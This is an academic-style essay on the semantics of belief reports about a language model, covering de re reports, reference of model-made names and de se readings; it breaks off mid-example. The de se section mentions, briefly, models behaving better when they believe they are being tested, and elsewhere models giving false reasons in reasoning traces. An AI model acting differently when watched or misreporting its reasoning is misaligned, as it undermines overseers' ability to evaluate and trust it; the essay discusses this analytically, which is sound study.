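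These states resemble sentences in that they have separable parts that can recombine, but the probes don't detect a predicate. Countries always go with "lives in", so the researchers could supply the predicate themselves once they had found a name and a country. The method would presumably give the same result for someone who had just left Italy as for someone who lives there.

The experiments also don't test roles. A shared tag could show that "Ann", "loves" and "Bob" belong together, but the same words could share a tag in "Bob loves Ann". Feng and colleagues leave this kind of binding to future work. They did find that their 50 directions partly reflect word order, which might be mistaken for a distinction of roles in simple sentences. A fair test should include "Bob is loved by Ann", which changes the order but keeps the roles. Models can usually identify who loves whom, so something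 in them must differ between "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann". We don't know whether the difference lies in how they combine the same parts.

### Variables in small programs

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small model from scratch to find the values of variables in programs. For example, a program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" among many irrelevant ones, and the model has to give the value of w. This requires following a chain of up to four steps. Since "w = j" and "j = w" are different instructions, the model must treat the two sides of the equals sign differently.

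Wu and colleagues trained the model, which has 37.8 million weights, on 450,000 programs. At first it guessed numbers and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to favour numbers near the top of the program, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent, and finally to follow the chains, which raised it to more than 99.9 per cent. They found one group of directions in its activations for numbers and another for variable names. Swapping in the values along these directions from a different program changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time for numbers and 87 per cent for variables.

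So a network of this type can learn to bind variables without anyone building that in. It doesn't follow that M has learned to do so from ordinary text, where roles are harder to identify than the two sides of an equals sign. The small model kept its early shortcut and used it when the answer was on the first line, so finding a systematic mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model uses it for every answer.

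Results from a larger model also give less reason to expect a complete list of inner sentences in one place. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B's activations as it read about objects moving between boxes. The probes could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the final token's activations. The information could still be spread over earlier tokens, and Field's form doesn't require a belief box to have a single location.

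A more serious limitation is that these experiments all concern facts given in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt note that such binding has to happen in the activations, whereas a model recalls facts learned in training from its weights. M's belief about Twain comes from training. A sententialist could say that M has the belief because its weights dispose it to form the right inner sentence when someone asks. But if having the belief requires the sentence to be in M's belief box already, these experiments are no evidence that it is there.

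### A board that works like a map

Othello-GPT's activations record what is on each square of the board. These states are more like a map than like sentences, and the relations among them match the layout of the board. Chalmers says that map-like states can be true or false even though they lack the structure of sentences, and that we can specify their content as a set of possible worlds. On his account, a mouse's map of its surroundings has this kind of content.

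The board might contain sentences, since its states for the 64 squares could amount to 64 simple sentences, such as "Square e4 is black." We could find out by checking whether the states for "e4 is black" and "d5 is black" share a part that stands for black. If they don't, the board is closer to the panel of lights. The original probing method can't settle this because, as Chalmers points out, it requires a separate probe for each proposition and ignores the proposition's structure. A map also has trouble with some contents that are easy to put into words. To record only that e4 or d5 is black, a map would have to leave both squares unsettled while ruling out the case where neither is black.

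The narrow rules that Othello-GPT seems to rely on, which Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", sometimes conflict. These conflicts matter for more general reports about the model's beliefs, though they don't make its state for e4 useless or sentence-like. "Othello-GPT believes that e4 is black" may be true when every relevant rule agrees, but "Othello-GPT believes that every legal move flips at least one disc" needs more support than a collection of rules that usually produce legal moves. For the second report to be true on Field's version of sentence-based semantics, the model would need an inner sentence about every legal move, and none of these experiments found one.

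### What if M has no inner sentences?

Suppose that M has no sentence-like states. On the inner form, "M believes that Twain was born in Missouri" is true only if M's belief box contains a suitable inner sentence. M has none, so this report and every other report that M believes something are determinately false. We would still have to explain why these false reports are so useful for predicting M's answers.

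The reports may instead have no truth value. Perhaps "believes" presupposes that its subject has a belief box, much as "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. Then "M does not believe that Twain was born in Missouri" would not be true either. Even "Either M believes it or it does not" would not be true, because neither half would be true on any interpretation. That sentence would be true if admissible interpretations merely disagreed. But "My toaster does not believe that Twain was born in Missouri" sounds true, if odd, so it is doubtful that "believes" carries this presupposition.

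The best option is probably to take "believes" to mean something weaker than Field's form. People used the word for centuries without knowing how brains store information. If neuroscientists discovered that human brains contain no inner sentences, we would not conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. Chalmers also holds that neither people nor AI systems need a language of thought to have propositional attitudes.

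A defender of inner sentences could argue that "believes" works like "water". People used the word "water" before anyone knew that water is H2O, but a liquid with a different composition would not be water. Perhaps "believes" likewise refers to whatever kind of state human beliefs turn out to be, and that kind is sentence-like. Chalmers considers a similar worry and replies that, on such a view, Martians who seemed to have beliefs might not have them. He thinks our words are less human-centred than that. We would let a chemist correct us about whether something is water, but a brain scan would hardly persuade us that someone who walks to a shop and tries the door never thought it was open.

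McKinsey's theory offers one weaker meaning for belief reports. On his view, a belief report classifies a mental state by the linguistic meaning of the complement clause, rather than relating the subject to a sentence or a proposition. This does not obviously require the state to have parts. A single light could be enough if it could mean the same as "The earth moves."

Fregean semantics has the same difficulty if BEL, its relation between a subject and a thought, requires an inner state whose parts match those of the thought, but a Fregean need not accept that requirement. We can use a structured object to describe a state that lacks the same structure. For example, the air in a room can be at 23.5 degrees without having one part for the 23 and another for the .5. Likewise, M might stand in BEL to a structured thought because of how it is disposed to answer and reason.

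| Theory | What the report requires of M | If M has no sentence-like states |
|---|---|---|
| sententialism, assent form | M would say yes to a translation | can be true |
| sententialism, inner form | M's belief box contains an inner sentence that translates the clause | false, or without a truth value |
| Fregean, BEL requires matching parts | M has a state with the structure of the thought | false, or without a truth value |
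| Fregean, BEL requires only dispositions | M answers and reasons in suitable ways | can be true |
| possible-worlds rule | M's states rule out the worlds where the clause is false | can be true |

The possible-worlds rule applies as easily to a map or a panel of lights as to a sentence, but it still has problems with names and theorems. The assent form and a dispositional BEL do not require inner sentences either, so the lack of such sentences is no reason to adopt the possible-worlds rule for every report about M.

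There may be no sharp line between sentence-like states and other states. For example, M could have separable parts for people and places but distinguish roles only in some contexts. If the inner form were correct and all the facts did not settle whether this structure was sentence-like enough, the report about Twain would be indeterminate. The other theories might still count it as determinately true.

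### Davidson and the dog

Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. His *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog barks up the oak, so it is natural to say it believes that the cat went up that tree. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but nothing the dog does seems to show whether it believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.

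Davidson thought that having a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, for example that trees grow and need water. He also argued that a believer must understand that it could be mistaken, and so must have the concept of belief. In his view, only a creature with language could have that concept.

Unlike the dog, M can discuss whether the oak is the oldest tree, say what trees need and explain how a biographer could be wrong about Twain's birthplace. Davidson's reasons for denying beliefs to the dog therefore don't apply to M. They don't show that M has beliefs either, since a system could produce the right words without meeting his requirements for belief. His argument also doesn't support Field's form, because he had in mind the language speakers use with each other and didn't require them to have inner sentences as well.

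The argument is weaker for animals than it first seems. If the dog's behaviour can't settle whether it thinks of the tree as an oak, it may be indeterminate whether "The dog believes that the cat went up an oak" is true. But it would be perverse to deny that the dog thinks the cat is up there. Many philosophers also reject the claim that believers need the concept of belief, since small children seem to believe things before they can think about beliefs. If dogs have beliefs, the assent form can't hold for all subjects, because dogs don't assent to translations of English sentences. A defender of the inner form would have to find inner sentences in dogs as well as in M.

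### Could a reasoning trace be the belief?

Many models now write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These steps are ordinary sentences, so they have separable parts and distinguish "Ann loves Bob" from "Bob loves Ann". Suppose M writes "Twain was born in Florida, Missouri" in its trace and then answers yes to our question. Could that line be the missing inner sentence?

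The trace can affect the answer, because M takes its earlier text as input when producing the next token. Millière and Buckner report that traces let models solve problems with many successive steps that they can't solve in a single pass. But Field's form requires the line to influence M in the way a belief with that meaning would, and some evidence suggests that traces can help in other ways. The logical validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and researchers have sometimes got better performance by training models on invalid or nonsensical traces. In such cases the tokens may help the model, but apparently not because of what they mean in English. These models were specially trained, so the finding doesn't show that M's line about Twain fails Field's requirement.

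Traces can also be inaccurate or incomplete. Chalmers cites work from 2023 in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. This casts doubt on an explanation in a trace that M answered yes because it remembered a biography. It casts less doubt on the line about Missouri, since people can also misreport why they believe something while correctly reporting what they believe.

A line in a trace isn't necessarily a belief, either. M may write "He was born in Tennessee" to see what would follow, then reject it two lines later. The line also can't explain why M wrote it. If M answers correctly with or without a trace, the trace only expresses information M already had.

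Researchers could test whether the line affects M's answer by changing "Missouri" to "Tennessee" and letting M continue. If M then answers that Twain was born in Tennessee, the line affected its answer, though M may only be following the text. If M still says Missouri, we should look for its belief elsewhere.

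## De re reports: beliefs about a particular object

"There is a writer who M believes was born in Missouri" is a de re report. If M believes that Mark Twain was born there, the report is true because of him, however M thinks of him, and a speaker who had forgotten both of his names could still make it. But "M believes that some writer was born in Missouri" could be true with no particular writer in mind, merely because M believes that millions of people have come from the state and a few of them must have written books.

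In the de re report, "there is a writer" is outside the complement clause but governs the missing subject of "was born in Missouri", which is inside that clause. Philosophers call this quantifying in.

### Ralph and Ortcutt

The standard example comes from a 1956 paper by Quine. In Lederman's version, Ralph sees a man by the docks and decides that he is a spy. Later Ralph watches the mayor's inaugural address on television. He thinks background checks would stop any spy from becoming mayor, so he decides that the mayor is not a spy. The man by the docks and the mayor are the same person, Ortcutt. Ralph seems to believe of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, although Ralph has reasoned sensibly throughout.

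Hintikka's rule works badly here. If we apply it to the man himself, Ralph has no belief worlds and so counts as believing everything, just as M did when we treated its contradictory answers as beliefs.

On Frege's view, Ralph is consistent because his two thoughts contain different senses of Ortcutt. But the view has trouble with reports that use "there is". Frege held that a name after "believes that" stands for its sense, so a sense, such as MARK TWAIN, should fill the gap in "M believes that ... was born in Missouri". A writer is a person, not a sense, so nothing could both be a writer and fill the gap. The report that there is a writer M believes was born in Missouri would therefore be false whatever M believed. Sententialists have the same problem with words, since a writer is not a word either.

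### Kaplan's suitable names

In 1968 David Kaplan proposed a way out that gives the person and the name separate places:

"M believes of x that he was born in Missouri" is true if and only if there is a name α such that α represents x to M and M believes "α was born in Missouri".

Here x is a man and α is a name or, for a Fregean, a sense. The report about a writer is then true only if some x is a writer and has a name of this kind.

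Kaplan wanted "represents" to mean more than "refers to". M can work out that the tallest writer born in Missouri was born in Missouri without knowing anything about anybody. The description may well pick out a real person, but M doesn't thereby have a belief about that person in particular. Kaplan therefore required that α come from x through a suitable causal history. He also required α to be vivid, meaning roughly that it has a substantial part in M's picture of the world.

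Ralph has two suitable names for Ortcutt, "the man by the docks" and "the mayor", so both reports about him are true. M's name "Mark Twain" is also suitable, if M has beliefs at all, because M learned it from a great deal of text about the man. But vividness comes in degrees. If M's training text mentioned an obscure novelist only once, in a library catalogue, it is unclear whether M could have a belief about her. It is equally unclear for a person who has read only that entry.

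### Ways of being acquainted with an object

David Lewis, and later Max Cresswell and Arnim von Stechow, made a similar repair to the possible-worlds rule. They replaced names with acquaintance relations, such as seeing someone or having read about him under a certain name. In outline:

The report "x believes of y that he is F" is true at a world w if and only if there is an acquaintance relation R such that x bears R to y alone in w, and in every world in Dox(x, w), the person x bears R to is F.

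Suppose M takes Twain and Clemens to be two men. In all of M's belief worlds, the man it has read about as "Mark Twain" was born in Missouri, and the man it has read about as "Samuel Clemens" was born in Tennessee. In the actual world, M bears both relations to one man. M therefore believes of him that he was born in Missouri, and also believes of him that he was born in Tennessee. M still has belief worlds, because in those worlds it bears the two relations to different men.

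De re reports are therefore a poor guide to M's answers, as all belief reports are on the Naive Russellian view.

The account must also limit which relations count as acquaintance, or "being the tallest writer born in Missouri" would count again. The limit has to allow acquaintance through books, since people today have beliefs about Twain and none of them has met him.

### Lederman's function from objects to senses

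Lederman points out that proposals like Kaplan's say what a whole report means without showing how its parts produce that meaning. He supplies the missing step by adding two functions to his rules for names and predicates. Each gap or pronoun in a sentence has a number, i. The function g assigns an object to each number, and the function h assigns one sense to each object. The context of the report supplies both. A variable with the number i then has the pair:

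⟨g(i), h(g(i))⟩

Bertrand Russell famously said that there is no "backward road" from reference to sense, because one object can have many senses. Lederman's h is such a road, but only within a context, which selects one of the senses. For our report, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Let the gap stand for a person x. Its pair is ⟨x, h(x)⟩.
2. "Was born in Missouri" has the pair ⟨f, BORN IN MISSOURI⟩, so the complement clause has the pair ⟨f(x), BORN IN MISSOURI ⊕ h(x)⟩.
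3. "Believes" accepts only thoughts, so it takes the second member of that pair. The result is M BEL (BORN IN MISSOURI ⊕ h(x)).
4. The report is true if and only if some x is a writer and meets the condition in step 3.

The variable x ranges over people throughout, and senses come in only through h. If h assigns MARK TWAIN to Twain, M's belief about him makes the report true. If h assigns SAMUEL CLEMENS to him, and M denies that Clemens was born in Missouri, Twain doesn't make the report true, though T. S. Eliot, who was born in St. Louis, still might.

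According to Lederman, an earlier Fregean proposal by Seth Yalcin allows a single context in which Plato knows that eight planets are bright and there are eight planets he doesn't know are bright, although there are only eight planets. Lederman's rule excludes this by giving each object only one sense. But the rule also prevents the two reports about Ortcutt from both being true in one context, unless Ralph believes a thought and its negation.

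Lederman therefore extends the theory. In the extended version, a report can be true even if the subject believes a different thought from the one the complement clause expresses, as long as the context relates that thought to the clause and the two thoughts are true in the same worlds. One such thought presents Ortcutt as the man Ralph actually saw by the docks, and another presents him as the actual mayor. The extension also lets people who think of Twain in different ways share a belief about him. Lederman admits that he has no general account of which thoughts a context makes available, so the extended theory often can't predict whether a report is true.

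### What ties M's state to Twain

Each of these repairs assumes that something connects M's way of thinking with Twain himself. The obvious candidate is a causal chain through books. Philosophers have worked out the details mostly for the names in a model's output, and they disagree about whether the model needs intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message. This false sentence is the only thing Luke has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because he got the name from people who used it for Peano. The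 ants' tracks have no such history and aren't about anyone.

If developers trained a model on the sentence Luke read, the model would receive the name with the same history. So having only text as input doesn't prevent a model's names from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model also needs a minimal intention to use names as its community does, and whether it could have one. They compare models with Izzy, an imaginary man who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. That is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is human and can presumably form intentions, so his case doesn't show that a model could refer without them.

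In Kripke's version of the causal theory, people who learn a name must intend to use it for whatever their source used it for. Someone who learns "Napoleon" from people talking about the emperor and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they aren't talking about the emperor. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions but argues that their design can serve the same purpose. The intention keeps a name's reference constant from one user to the next, and training does this by making a model use words as its training text does. Koch thinks that even people, after learning a name, need only avoid forming an intention to use it differently.

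Green replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial. Wheeler (2025) denies in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that the names a model uses belong to human chains of communication. He thinks the model's output can still be meaningful and true or false because of what its designers intended.

In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp argues that human words get their meaning from both the language and the speaker's beliefs and intentions, while a model's words get theirs only from the language. On this view, "Mark Twain" in M's output can have the reference it already has in English, without depending on M's intentions.

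Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that causal chains may work for names, but not for most other words. They ask what object a chain for "democracy" could lead back to, or what place a model's "here" could pick out. They also argue that referring is something people do with words, so neither a model without communicative intentions nor its words can refer. The point about "democracy" doesn't affect a report about Twain, because "Twain" is a name. A person can also think about Twain without communicating anything, for instance while lying awake wondering where he was born, so the point about communicative intentions doesn't show that a model can't have beliefs about him.

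If M has a belief, a causal chain can settle whom it is about, but none of these accounts of names shows that M has one. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page of a biography of Shakespeare blowing into a malfunctioning photocopier. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, but the photocopier has no beliefs about him.

### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald then raise what they call the novel reference problem for any account on which a model's names get all their reference from earlier human use. One example is "Marion Starlight", a name GPT-4 made up for a historical figure. A stronger example is a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no one had used a name for them before.

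Human intentions could still supply the reference at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions | How they might help | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| people who rate answers during training | they align the model's use of words with human goals | models without this training could probably name things too |
| the developers | the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to stand for temperatures, even ones nobody has thought of | two teams could build the same model, one for chat and one for measuring how probable sentences are, and only the first team's would refer |
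| the user | the user wants the new name to stand for whatever the model describes | a random generator could produce the same prompt by chance |
| the reader | a word's meaning depends on what readers could learn from it | a frog that reliably croaked something like "rain" before wet days would be using an English word |

Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising of the four, if it can avoid giving meaning to frogs. An interpretationist can answer more simply that the model has its own intentions and names things as people do. We could also deny that the new names refer, while accepting that a model's ordinary names do. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this view, though it implies that apparently meaningful text has no meaning.

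Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar position from Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer and supply information about it, from consumers, who rely on the producers. Grindrod thinks that, on this account, models can use words meaningfully but can't be producers. Koch, by contrast, thinks a model could in principle introduce a name with a description, such as "Quill is the window on the left", though it can't name things by pointing at them.

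A de re report may be true even if the new name refers to nothing. Suppose M draws a house in text characters, calls one window "Quill" and says that Quill is above the door. The report "There is a window in the drawing that M believes is above the door" requires M to have some way of thinking of the window, but not a name for it. M takes in the characters that make up the window as it writes, so its causal link to the window is much shorter than its link to Twain. The novel reference problem is therefore more serious for M's words than for its beliefs.

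### When a de re report is determinate

A de re report can be determinate when the opaque report isn't, because it leaves open how the subject thinks of the object. Suppose a user pastes in a biography that uses both of Twain's names, and M says, "He was born in Missouri." All the facts about M might be consistent with two interpretations. On one, M believes the thought containing MARK TWAIN but not the one containing SAMUEL CLEMENS, and on the other it is the reverse.

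| Report | M's thought contains MARK TWAIN | M's thought contains SAMUEL CLEMENS | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri (opaque) | true | false | indeterminate |
| M believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri (opaque) | false | true | indeterminate |
| M believes of Twain that he was born in Missouri | true | true | determinately true |

The last row assumes that any suitable way of thinking of Twain is enough, as it is on Kaplan's account and the acquaintance account. On Lederman's basic rule, if h assigns MARK TWAIN to the man, the de re report is as indeterminate as the first opaque one. Lederman mentions an alternative on which each object has a special de re sense that h always selects. Anyone who believes a thought about the object in a suitable way would also believe the matching thought with the de re sense. The de re report is then determinately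 true again, but Ralph seems to end up believing a thought and its negation.

A de re report can also be indeterminate because of the speaker. Suppose M firmly accepts that Mark Twain was born in Missouri and firmly denies that Samuel Clemens was. A user points to a photograph of the man and says, "M believes that he was born in Missouri." If nothing in the conversation favours either name, the context doesn't determine what h selects. On Lederman's basic rule, the report is true if h selects MARK TWAIN and false if it selects SAMUEL CLEMENS, even though nothing about M is unsettled. The user can fix this by saying which name she has in mind, but then her report no longer leaves open how M thinks of him.

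The other danger is that nothing determines which object the belief is about. An American novelist called Winston Churchill was born in St. Louis in 1871, three years before the British prime minister of the same name. Suppose M conflates the two men and outputs "Winston Churchill was born in Missouri". Koch describes Evans's view that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Far more text is about the prime minister, so on this view M probably has a false belief about him.

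If the namesakes were two obscure novelists, with about equal amounts of text about each, neither source would dominate. It could then be indeterminate whether M believes of either one in particular that he was born in Missouri. The sentence "There is a novelist who M believes was born in Missouri" could still be determinately true, because M's belief would be about one novelist or the other on each admissible interpretation.

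Models can often distinguish such uses. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss "kiwi", which can mean a fruit or a bird, and cite research on the language model BERT in which activations for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Researchers could check whether activations for "Winston Churchill" form separate clusters in passages about novels and passages about war. The surrounding words may also make clear which man a model is writing about.

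"Marion Starlight" is harder, because the name had no earlier use to separate. The description fits Robespierre, but Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. GPT-4's description may have been about Robespierre from the start, or GPT-4 may have put together a plausible revolutionary one sentence at a time. Researchers could return to an early point in the description and ask GPT-4 many times who Starlight is. If it nearly always answered "Robespierre", that would be fair evidence that its earlier statements were already about him. If its answers were split between the two men, it was probably indeterminate at that point whether GPT-4 had any belief about Robespierre under the name "Starlight".

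## Coindexed readings: pronouns and worlds tied to the rest of the report

The sentence "Ann told Beth that she was late" leaves it unclear who was late. Linguists distinguish the possible readings with numbers called indices, and expressions with the same index get their value from the same source. In "Ann₁ told Beth₂ that she₁ was late", the pronoun has the same index as "Ann", so it refers to Ann. With the index 2 it would refer to Beth, and with the index 3 to somebody else, whom the listener has to identify from the conversation.

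This also works when the earlier expression isn't a name. In "Every model₁ believes that it₁ is reliable", "it" stands for each model in turn. Linguists say that "every model" binds "it". *Non-Redundancy*, a study of the rules for pronouns, gives three conditions for binding. The pronoun and its binder must share an index, the pronoun must be in the binder's scope (roughly, the part of the sentence the binder governs), and no other expression with the same index may come between them.

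Pronouns in a belief report have indices. On a widely held view, the report also contains unspoken variables that stand for worlds, and these have indices too.

### Two winners who lost

The main evidence for world variables comes from examples that the linguist Janet Dean Fodor discussed in 1970. In Lederman's version, Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan are running in four different races. John believes that two of them lost, but he has no idea which two. In fact all four won. It seems true to say:

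"John believes two winners lost."

John doesn't think that anyone won and lost the same race, so the report is false on the opaque reading. It is also false on the de re reading, "There are two winners who John believes lost", because there is no particular runner who he believes lost. The report is true on what linguists call a third reading. This reading is puzzling because "two" seems to belong inside John's belief, while "winners", the speaker's description of the runners, seems to belong outside it.

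The usual solution gives "winners" and "lost" separate world variables. Write w for the world that the whole report is about, and v for John's belief worlds, which "believes" brings in. The operator that binds w is above "believes" in the structure of the sentence, and the one that binds v is below it. The three readings then differ as follows:

| Reading | What the report requires | In this case |
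|---|---|---|
| opaque | in every belief world v, two people who won in v lost in v | false |
| third | in every belief world v, two people who won in w lost in v | true |
| de re | two people who won in w are such that they lost in every belief world v | false |

The people who won in w are Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan. On the third reading, the losers can be Ann and Bill in one belief world and Bill and Dan in another.

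Lederman gives a case in which "winners" cannot refer to the people who won in the actual world. John believes, correctly but for bad reasons, that two of Emma, Frank and Grace lost. All three could easily have won, and he would still have believed it. So it could have been that John thought two winners lost. Here "winners" means the people who would have won, so its world variable has to get its value from "it could have been", much as "she" can get its value from "Ann".

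If every variable could take either index, the sentence would have readings that speakers never give it. Suppose John thinks that Ed and Fay won, when in fact they lost. If "winners" took v and "lost" took w, then "John believes two winners lost" would be true, because Ed and Fay won in every one of John's belief worlds and lost in the actual world. But no one would describe John's mistake that way. In 2000 the linguist Orin Percus proposed that a verb's own world variable must have the same index as the nearest operator above it that binds worlds. Under this rule, "lost" must take v, while "winners" can take either v or w, so the unwanted reading is excluded.

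The same kind of report can be true of a model that sorts files. Suppose a folder contains four contracts, all still valid, and M has read a mistaken note that says two of them have expired but not which two. The user can truly say, "M believes that two valid contracts have expired," even though M understands the word "valid" and there is no particular contract it believes has expired.

A third reading, like a de re reading, can be determinate when the opaque reading isn't. Suppose M believes that two of the four contracts mention Ohio, but no fact settles whether M thinks of the contracts as valid or only as signed. "M believes that two valid contracts mention Ohio" is then indeterminate on the opaque reading. It is determinately true on the third reading, because "valid" is the user's description of the contracts and M needs no view about whether they are valid.

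Under Percus's restriction, we can describe the things M's belief is about in our own terms, but the verb must describe how things are in M's belief worlds. So the report that M believes Twain was born in Missouri is true only if Twain was born in Missouri in all of those worlds. If M has only the category "Missourish", which includes people who merely grew up in the state, we can't make the report true by treating "born in Missouri" as our own description of that category.

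### The same reading with senses

On Lederman's Fregean semantics, "believes" takes a thought rather than a set of worlds, so changing the world in which we evaluate "winners" is not enough. John doesn't believe any relevant thought that contains the sense WINNERS. Lederman's solution is to replace that sense:

1. An unspoken world variable picks out w.
2. An unspoken word, which he writes RIG, turns "winners" into a property that someone has in any world if and only if they won in w. Here it applies to the same four people everywhere.
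3. The context supplies a sense for that property, such as the list ANN, BILL, CAROL AND DAN.
4. The report is true if and only if John BEL (TWO ⊕ ANN, BILL, CAROL AND DAN ⊕ LOST).

John believes that thought, so the report is true. Another rule keeps WINNERS in the thought the speaker expresses with the whole sentence, because the speaker does think of them as winners.

This version is more complicated than the possible-worlds version, but it handles a case that the possible-worlds version gets wrong. Bill comes downstairs to a smashed window and an empty safe, and concludes that one person robbed him. In fact a bird broke the window and his wife took the silver to be cleaned. It seems true that Bill wishes that the person who robbed him had never robbed anyone. The opaque reading is wrong, because he isn't wishing for a robber who robs nobody. If we evaluate "the person who robbed him"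 in the actual world, it picks out no one, so the complement clause is true in no possible world. But a sense such as PERSON WHO IN FACT ROBBED BILL can be part of Bill's wish even though it picks out no one. An agent that wrongly thinks somebody deleted its files could have a similar wish, if it has wishes at all.

As with de re reports, Lederman has no full account of how context determines the sense. The user's report about the contracts can therefore be indeterminate if M thinks of them both by their file names and as "everything in the blue folder".

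### A runner who doesn't recognise himself

Pronouns raise a similar question in reports such as "M believes that it is being tested". The system cards that developers published with their models in 2026 include such reports. These reports matter because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

On the free reading, "it" has its own index and gets its value from the conversation. For example, the user may be pointing at a spreadsheet that M has been asked about. On the coindexed reading, "it" has the same index as "M", so the reported belief is about M. On the de se reading, M holds this belief in the first-person way and could express it by saying "I am being tested."

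Lederman illustrates the difference between coindexed and de se readings with a runner, Bekele, who sees himself in a race on television, doesn't recognise himself, and hopes that the man on the screen will win. We can truly say "Bekele wants himself to win", but not "Bekele wants to win", which requires a first-person desire. Some languages mark this difference in belief reports. Percus and Sauerland (2003), in *On the LFs of Attitude Reports*, note that the Italian "John crede di essere un criminale" has only a de se reading, while the English "John thinks that he is a criminal" can also be true if John sees himself in a film and thinks the man is a criminal, without recognising himself.

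A set of belief worlds doesn't record which person in each world the subject takes itself to be. Following David Lewis, Percus and Sauerland therefore use pairs ⟨y, v⟩, where v is a world compatible with what the subject thinks and y is the individual in v that the subject identifies as itself. For M, the readings are:

- **Free:** there is an acquaintance relation R that M bears to the thing the speaker means, and in every pair ⟨y, v⟩, someone is testing whatever y bears R to in v.
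- **Coindexed:** the same, except that the thing M bears R to is M.
- **De se:** in every pair ⟨y, v⟩, someone is testing y in v.

Everything is identical to itself, and Percus and Sauerland count identity as an acquaintance relation. So whenever the de se reading is true, the coindexed one is true too. Bekele's case shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

That raises the possibility that English has no separate de se reading, and that first-person belief is just one way of making a coindexed report true. Percus and Sauerland argue against this with a story about four drunken election candidates who watch their own speeches on television without recognising themselves:

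| Candidate | What he thinks | Thinks of himself, in some way, that he will win | Thinks of John, in some way, that he will win | Thinks "I'll win" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | "I'll win" | yes | yes | yes |
| Bill | "I'll lose, but the first speaker will win" (the speaker is Bill) | yes | no | no |
| Sam | "I'll lose, but the second speaker will win" (the speaker is Sam) | yes | no | no |
| Peter | "I'll lose, but the third speaker will win" (the speaker is John) | no | yes | no |

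"Only John thinks that he will win the election" sounds true. It would be false on the coindexed reading because of Bill and Sam, and false on a free reading about John because of Peter. John is alone only in the last column, so the sentence must have a de se reading. Percus and Sauerland acknowledge that the argument depends on where the phrase "there is an acquaintance relation" goes in the sentence. They place it after "only John" so that each candidate can have his own way of thinking of himself. A different placement might weaken the argument.

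Fregeans can make the same distinction with a special first-person sense. Lederman lets a pronoun carry a star as well as a number, and the function h, which supplies senses, must give a starred pronoun a first-person one. The de se report is then true if M stands in BEL to a thought made up of BEING TESTED and M's first-person sense of itself. This assumes that M has such a sense. M's use of "I" is some evidence that it does, but M could have learned to produce the word without thinking of itself in any special way.

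M can be in a position like Bekele's. Suppose a researcher removes the names from a transcript of a test that M took yesterday and asks M what is happening in it. M replies, "Someone is testing that model." M then has a belief about M, if the model in the transcript counts as M, but it doesn't believe that anyone is testing it now, so it has no reason to behave better than usual. To predict whether a model will behave differently in tests, we need the de se reading.

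### What "M" and "it" pick out

Whether the model in yesterday's transcript counts as M depends on what "M" refers to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks a similar question about the thing a user is addressing, to which he attributes "quasi-beliefs" that don't require a mind. The candidates he considers, which Beckmann and Butlin also discuss, include:

- **The model.** In effect, this is the weights.
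- **A physical instance.** This is the model running on particular hardware, so a user might talk to several in one conversation.
- **A virtual instance.** This is the model as it runs on a single conversation, on whatever hardware.
- **A thread.** This is a series of instances, each of which takes over the context of the conversation from the one before. It can continue even if the company switches to a different model halfway through.

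A virtual thing can be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. The cart runs on machines around the world, but a customer can still rely on it to keep what they put in it.

Chalmers favours threads, partly because companies switch models within a conversation, for instance by sending a hard question to a slower reasoning model. On the virtual-instance view, the user would then be talking to two individuals. Beckmann and Butlin accept this consequence. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), their reason is that a model's attention mechanism carries organised information from one token to later ones, which gives the virtual instance something like psychological continuity. A new model gets the text of the conversation but not the old model's activations.

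People who write about AI welfare face the same choice. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts the view that each conversation thread has its own welfare with the view that the base model is the subject of welfare. Ordinary use of a model's name doesn't settle this choice. "M was trained last spring" is about the weights, "M has crashed" is probably about a running copy, and "M has lost track of what I asked" is about one conversation.

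### A three-by-three table

Suppose nothing settles whether "M" refers to the weights, a running copy on a particular machine, or the thread. "It" could also refer to any of the three, which gives nine combinations.

The following case is invented. Training has left M inclined to think "I am being tested" in every conversation and on every machine, so the weights, the copy and the thread all have an equal claim to this first-person belief. In this conversation, a user has also mentioned that engineers are testing the copy that M is running on, and M has accepted this. M has no other opinions about what anyone is testing. Each cell gives the truth value of "M believes that it is being tested" for one combination:

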